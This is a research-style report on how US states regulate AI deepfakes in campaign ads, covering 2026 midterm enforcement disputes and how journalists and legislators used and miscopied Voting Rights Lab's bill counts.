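Most of the more than 220 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found did not disclose their origins, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Goldin (2026) likewise concluded in the Associated Press report *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not stopped AI ads from running without disclosure. Voters in much of the country were seeing unlabeled AI ads, but this does not mean that most of the ads were illegal. Some states have no law, and others, like Florida, require a notice only for certain content.

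Candidates mostly tried to enforce the laws themselves. In Texas, state representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September against her Republican opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). His campaign had run AI-generated ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's ban covers the 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argued that those days should be counted back from the start of early voting. The campaign later removed the ads, which a spokesperson called "obvious parody". The dispute was about two weak points that critics had identified in 2024: the time window and the line between deception and satire.

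In Wisconsin, Representative Derrick Van Orden posted an AI-generated video in which his Democratic opponent for Congress, Rebecca Cooke, appeared to say she wanted to take advantage of corruption. Cooke's lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and he replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". Walker does not mention a claim under the state's disclaimer law, which might not have helped because it covers communications that committees pay for and this was a post on X. A North Carolina candidate sent a similar letter, although her state has no law on AI in campaign ads.

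In July 2026 Joseph Chaplik, a Republican running for Congress, sued a political action committee for defamation and said that its ads had violated Arizona's laws on AI images (Fischer, 2026, *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*). Chaplik had sponsored H.B. 2394 with Representative Kolodin, according to the introduced bill (Arizona Legislature, *HB 2394*). As a public figure he could get only a declaration under that law, so it makes sense that he sued for defamation too. In September, Democratic state representative Lorena Austin said that social media images of a "Demócratas por Biggs" campaign, supporting the Republican candidate for governor, were fake (Rummel and Barchenger, 2026, *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*).

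CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) described the dispute over the ad in October as a precedent-setting case. When reporters covered that case, the Arizona lawsuit and the Texas complaint, all three were still accusations, and no penalty had been imposed. In Montana, a judge ruled before the election in favor of the committee accused of breaking the law.

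## How journalists and legislators have used the work

Most of the press coverage of Voting Rights Lab's AI work appeared between 26 March 2024, when the group released its analysis, and 24 April, when CQ Roll Call published a story. Evidence that legislators used the work is much harder to find.

### The spring 2024 stories

Voting Rights Lab offered reporters a count of bills, a comparison of Wisconsin, Florida and Arizona, and interviews with its vice president Megan Bellamy. StateScoop used all three, as did the States Newsroom story that ran in Hoptown Chronicle. The Hill's *New Hampshire House passes AI election rules after Biden deepfake* used only the count, as did the passage that Election Law Blog quoted from a national news report on Wisconsin's law.

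| Story | Figure given | Three-state comparison | Quotes Bellamy | Reporting of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateScoop | More than 100 bills in 40 legislatures "this year" | Yes | Yes | Interview with the head of NewDEAL |
| Hoptown Chronicle, from States Newsroom | 101 bills since the start of 2023 | Yes, with more states added | Yes | Gaps in the laws; local interviews in some editions |
| CQ Roll Call | At least 39 states, no source credited | Yes | Yes | Bills and a hearing in Congress |
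| The Hill | More than 100 bills in 39 legislatures | No | No | New Hampshire vote; federal rule-making |
| Report quoted on Election Law Blog | Over 100 bills in 40 legislatures | Not in the quoted passage | Not in the quoted passage | New Hampshire robocall investigation |

StateScoop followed the analysis most closely, covering the three states with comments from Bellamy. It then asked Debbie Cox Bultan, NewDEAL's chief executive, what states could do without new laws. She described exercises in which election workers rehearse their response to a deepfake, and public information campaigns in New Mexico and Michigan.

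Zachary Roth of States Newsroom used the analysis mainly to look for weaknesses. He added Utah, Indiana and New Mexico to the comparison and reported on Oregon's law, which was enacted the day after Voting Rights Lab published the analysis. Bellamy told him that legislators were "working off of examples that they've already seen", referring to the Slovakian recordings and the Biden robocalls.

CQ Roll Call contrasted the states with Congress, where several bills would have banned certain deepfakes instead of requiring a label. It also reported that New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, asked for uniform federal rules at a Senate hearing. Voting Rights Lab's analysis covers only state legislation, so CQ Roll Call had to use other sources for the federal part of the story.

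Good Morning America's *States are cracking down on deepfakes ahead of the 2024 election*, published in the same weeks that spring, relied on a different source, Public Citizen, which had found bills in 41 states since January 2023. It also quoted Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, who thought legislators had concentrated too much on fake images of candidates. He was more worried about mass texts giving voters the wrong polling place and about cloned voices of local election officials. The stories based on Voting Rights Lab's analysis gave these threats less attention.

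### How the March figure changed

Voting Rights Lab reported 100 bills in 39 states in its newsletter, without giving a start date. The press figures of 101 bills and 40 states differ slightly, but this is probably harmless. Voting Rights Lab may have added a bill from one more state between sending the newsletter and answering reporters' questions.

The start dates matter more. A StateScoop reader would conclude that legislators had reacted suddenly to the election year, producing more than 100 bills in under three months, or about 35 a month, while a States Newsroom reader would think about the same number had taken nearly 15 months, or roughly seven a month.

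It is not clear which description is right. Some bills fit both, such as Wisconsin's A.B. 664, which dates from November 2023 and became law in March 2024. A bill introduced and rejected in spring 2023 would fit only the States Newsroom version. Public Citizen's list is slight evidence for the longer period, because it has only about 90 bills from all the 2024 sessions, so 100 by late March looks high for one year. But Voting Rights Lab's broader definition could also explain the higher count. The safest way to cite the figure is as 100 bills in 39 states as of 26 March 2024, without a start date.

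Other organisations republished both versions. Electionline, a news digest on election administration, reposted the opening of StateScoop's story, including the words "this year". States Newsroom's version spread further because its outlets let others republish their work under a Creative Commons licence and some state newsrooms produced their own editions. Hoptown Chronicle took the story from the Kentucky Lantern. *PA & Other States Push To Combat AI Threat To Elections* (Roth and Cole, 2024), the Pennsylvania edition, ran on a local news site in Newtown, and NewDEAL reposted it on its website. The Valley News carried the New Hampshire Bulletin's edition. All of them kept the figure of 101 and the 2023 start date.

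These editions often made good use of the national material. The New Hampshire Bulletin checked a local bill for one of the gaps Roth had found, and reported that the bill covered manipulated images made without generative AI. It also reported that half the members of the House Election Law Committee had opposed the bill, and that critics had warned of a "chilling effect" on expression. In Pennsylvania, Roth and Cole interviewed two state representatives with their own AI bills, one of which had just cleared a committee 21 to 4.

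CQ Roll Call reported that at least 39 states were "considering" measures to add transparency to deepfake ads or calls. The number almost certainly came from Voting Rights Lab, since the story quotes Bellamy and covers the same three states. But Voting Rights Lab had counted every state with a bill, including Wisconsin, which already had a law. It also counted bills that would punish deception instead of requiring a label. ArcaMax carried the story through syndication. Newsmax (2024) then rewrote it and repeated the 39 states, crediting Roll Call but not Voting Rights Lab, so its readers could not tell who had counted the bills or what the count included.

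Voting Rights Lab revised its analysis in June and replaced the March total with a higher one that matches none of the stories, so readers can no longer use the source to check the totals reported in them.

### Mistakes that spread with the analysis

Some of the analysis's errors also appeared in press coverage. Voting Rights Lab had dated New Hampshire's January primary to February, and StateScoop and States Newsroom both placed the Biden robocalls in February. The two outlets more likely copied the mistake than made it independently. CQ Roll Call and The Hill gave the correct month.

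Reporters repeated Voting Rights Lab's error about Wisconsin's law, and one outlet made it worse. The law covers outside political committees as well as campaigns, but Voting Rights Lab wrote that it applied to "campaign-affiliated" entities. StateScoop and CQ Roll Call said much the same. States Newsroom reported that the law covered only content created by campaigns, so deepfakes from outside groups would be unaffected. Its Kentucky, Pennsylvania and New Hampshire editions all repeated the mistake.

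StateScoop wrongly reported that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, allows exceptions for satire, parody and public figures. Voting Rights Lab had attributed those exceptions to Arizona's bills.

### Evidence from legislatures

Legislators are an obvious audience for a database of bills, but Voting Rights Lab describes its readers only vaguely. In its newsletter, it describes The Markup as an update for "voting rights insiders", which could mean legislators and their staff, or mostly advocates and lawyers. The organisation also campaigns for legislation, so it presumably talks to lawmakers. A committee memo, testimony or a bill analysis that names Voting Rights Lab as a source would be better evidence that legislators use its work. The surveys of deepfake laws prepared for legislators in Montana and Wyoming do not cite it on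 AI, and neither does the material presented in Vermont by NCSL, the legislatures' national organisation.

In March 2024, members of a Montana interim committee asked for examples of how other states regulated AI in elections. Power (2024), a legislative research analyst, answered with a table of state laws in *Regulating the Use of AI in Elections*. Her listed sources were an NCSL web page and links to individual statutes and bills. For Wisconsin, she listed only a 1973 law against false statements about candidates and missed the AI disclaimer law that the governor had signed two months earlier. She had probably not seen Voting Rights Lab's analysis, since it begins its comparison with the law she missed.

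The Wyoming survey shows the advantage of reading the statutes directly. Wangen (2024), an intern in the legislature's legal division, cited laws and bills in the footnotes of *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation*. She correctly reported the limits on injunctions and damages under Arizona's H.B. 2394. Her memo is dated 20 June, two days after Voting Rights Lab published a revision that misstated those remedies.

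Vermont's legislators received their information from NCSL in April 2025, in connection with bill S.23. In their slides, *Deepfakes in Elections*, Underhill and Kuckuk recommended NCSL's own pages and three databases, run by the German Marshall Fund, the news site Rest of World and Purdue University. Those databases track deepfakes and other uses of AI in elections, not legislation, so they do not compete directly with Voting Rights Lab's. The accompanying paper by Hooshidary and Kuckuk (2024), *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, links mainly to statutes, bills and NCSL pages.

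NCSL's slides also told the Vermont legislators that the research on whether labels work was unclear, that the effects were small, and that a label might hurt the campaign that used it. Voting Rights Lab's analysis does not address whether labels work.

Advocacy groups brief legislators on deepfakes. Minutes of the Alaska Senate State Affairs Committee list Ilana Beller as a witness at a February 2025 presentation on deepfakes and chatbots (Alaska State Legislature, 2025). Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* identifies her as an organising manager at Public Citizen.

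Voting Rights Lab probably took its ranking of Wisconsin as the "tenth state" to pass an AI election law from the press, rather than being the source for a legislator's web page that gives the same ranking. The page, on the Wisconsin State Legislature's website, belongs to an author of the state's AI bill and reposts a news story whose headline calls Wisconsin the "10th state" to pass such a law before the 2024 elections. Voting Rights Lab's newsletter used nearly the same words and attached a link to "tenth state". The news story quotes a statement made on the Thursday of the signing, and the newsletter item first appeared the following Monday. Taking the ranking from the press may also explain why it does not fit the organisation's later count of 14 states.

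These records don't show that lawmakers rely on Voting Rights Lab for AI legislation, while their use of NCSL is easy to show. Lawmakers and their staff may still use the tracker without saying so. A staff member who finds a law through a tracker will normally cite the law, and a legislator who first reads about a bill in The Markup has no reason to mention it.

### Which trackers reporters cited before the midterms

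Reporters had begun using other counts before the 2024 election. NBC News used the Brennan Center's in July, and Axios made its own in September. In coverage of the 2026 midterms, the usual sources were Public Citizen and NCSL:

| Story | Month in 2026 | Source of the count | States with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric Update | May | Public Citizen | 30 |
| Pluribus News | July | Public Citizen | 31 |
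| Curi and Deehan | August | NCSL | 29 in effect, two struck down |
| Kansas Press Association | October | NCSL | 31 |

The July story, Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*, called the midterms the first major test of these laws. The October article, by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, also mentioned her university's tracker.

The simplest explanation for the change is that Voting Rights Lab had stopped publishing totals for AI bills, so reporters had nothing recent to quote. Reporters also needed different information. In March 2024, few states had laws and the number of bills was the news, but by 2026 readers needed to know which states had rules in force. Public Citizen and NCSL both keep public lists that show this. Public Citizen also announced Maryland's law as the 30th and made Beller available to comment, much as Voting Rights Lab had provided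 a new count and made Bellamy available two years earlier.

Reporters still use Voting Rights Lab's work on its main subject, access to voting. Democracy Docket, for example, relied on the Lab's 2025 counts of new state laws that improved or restricted that access.
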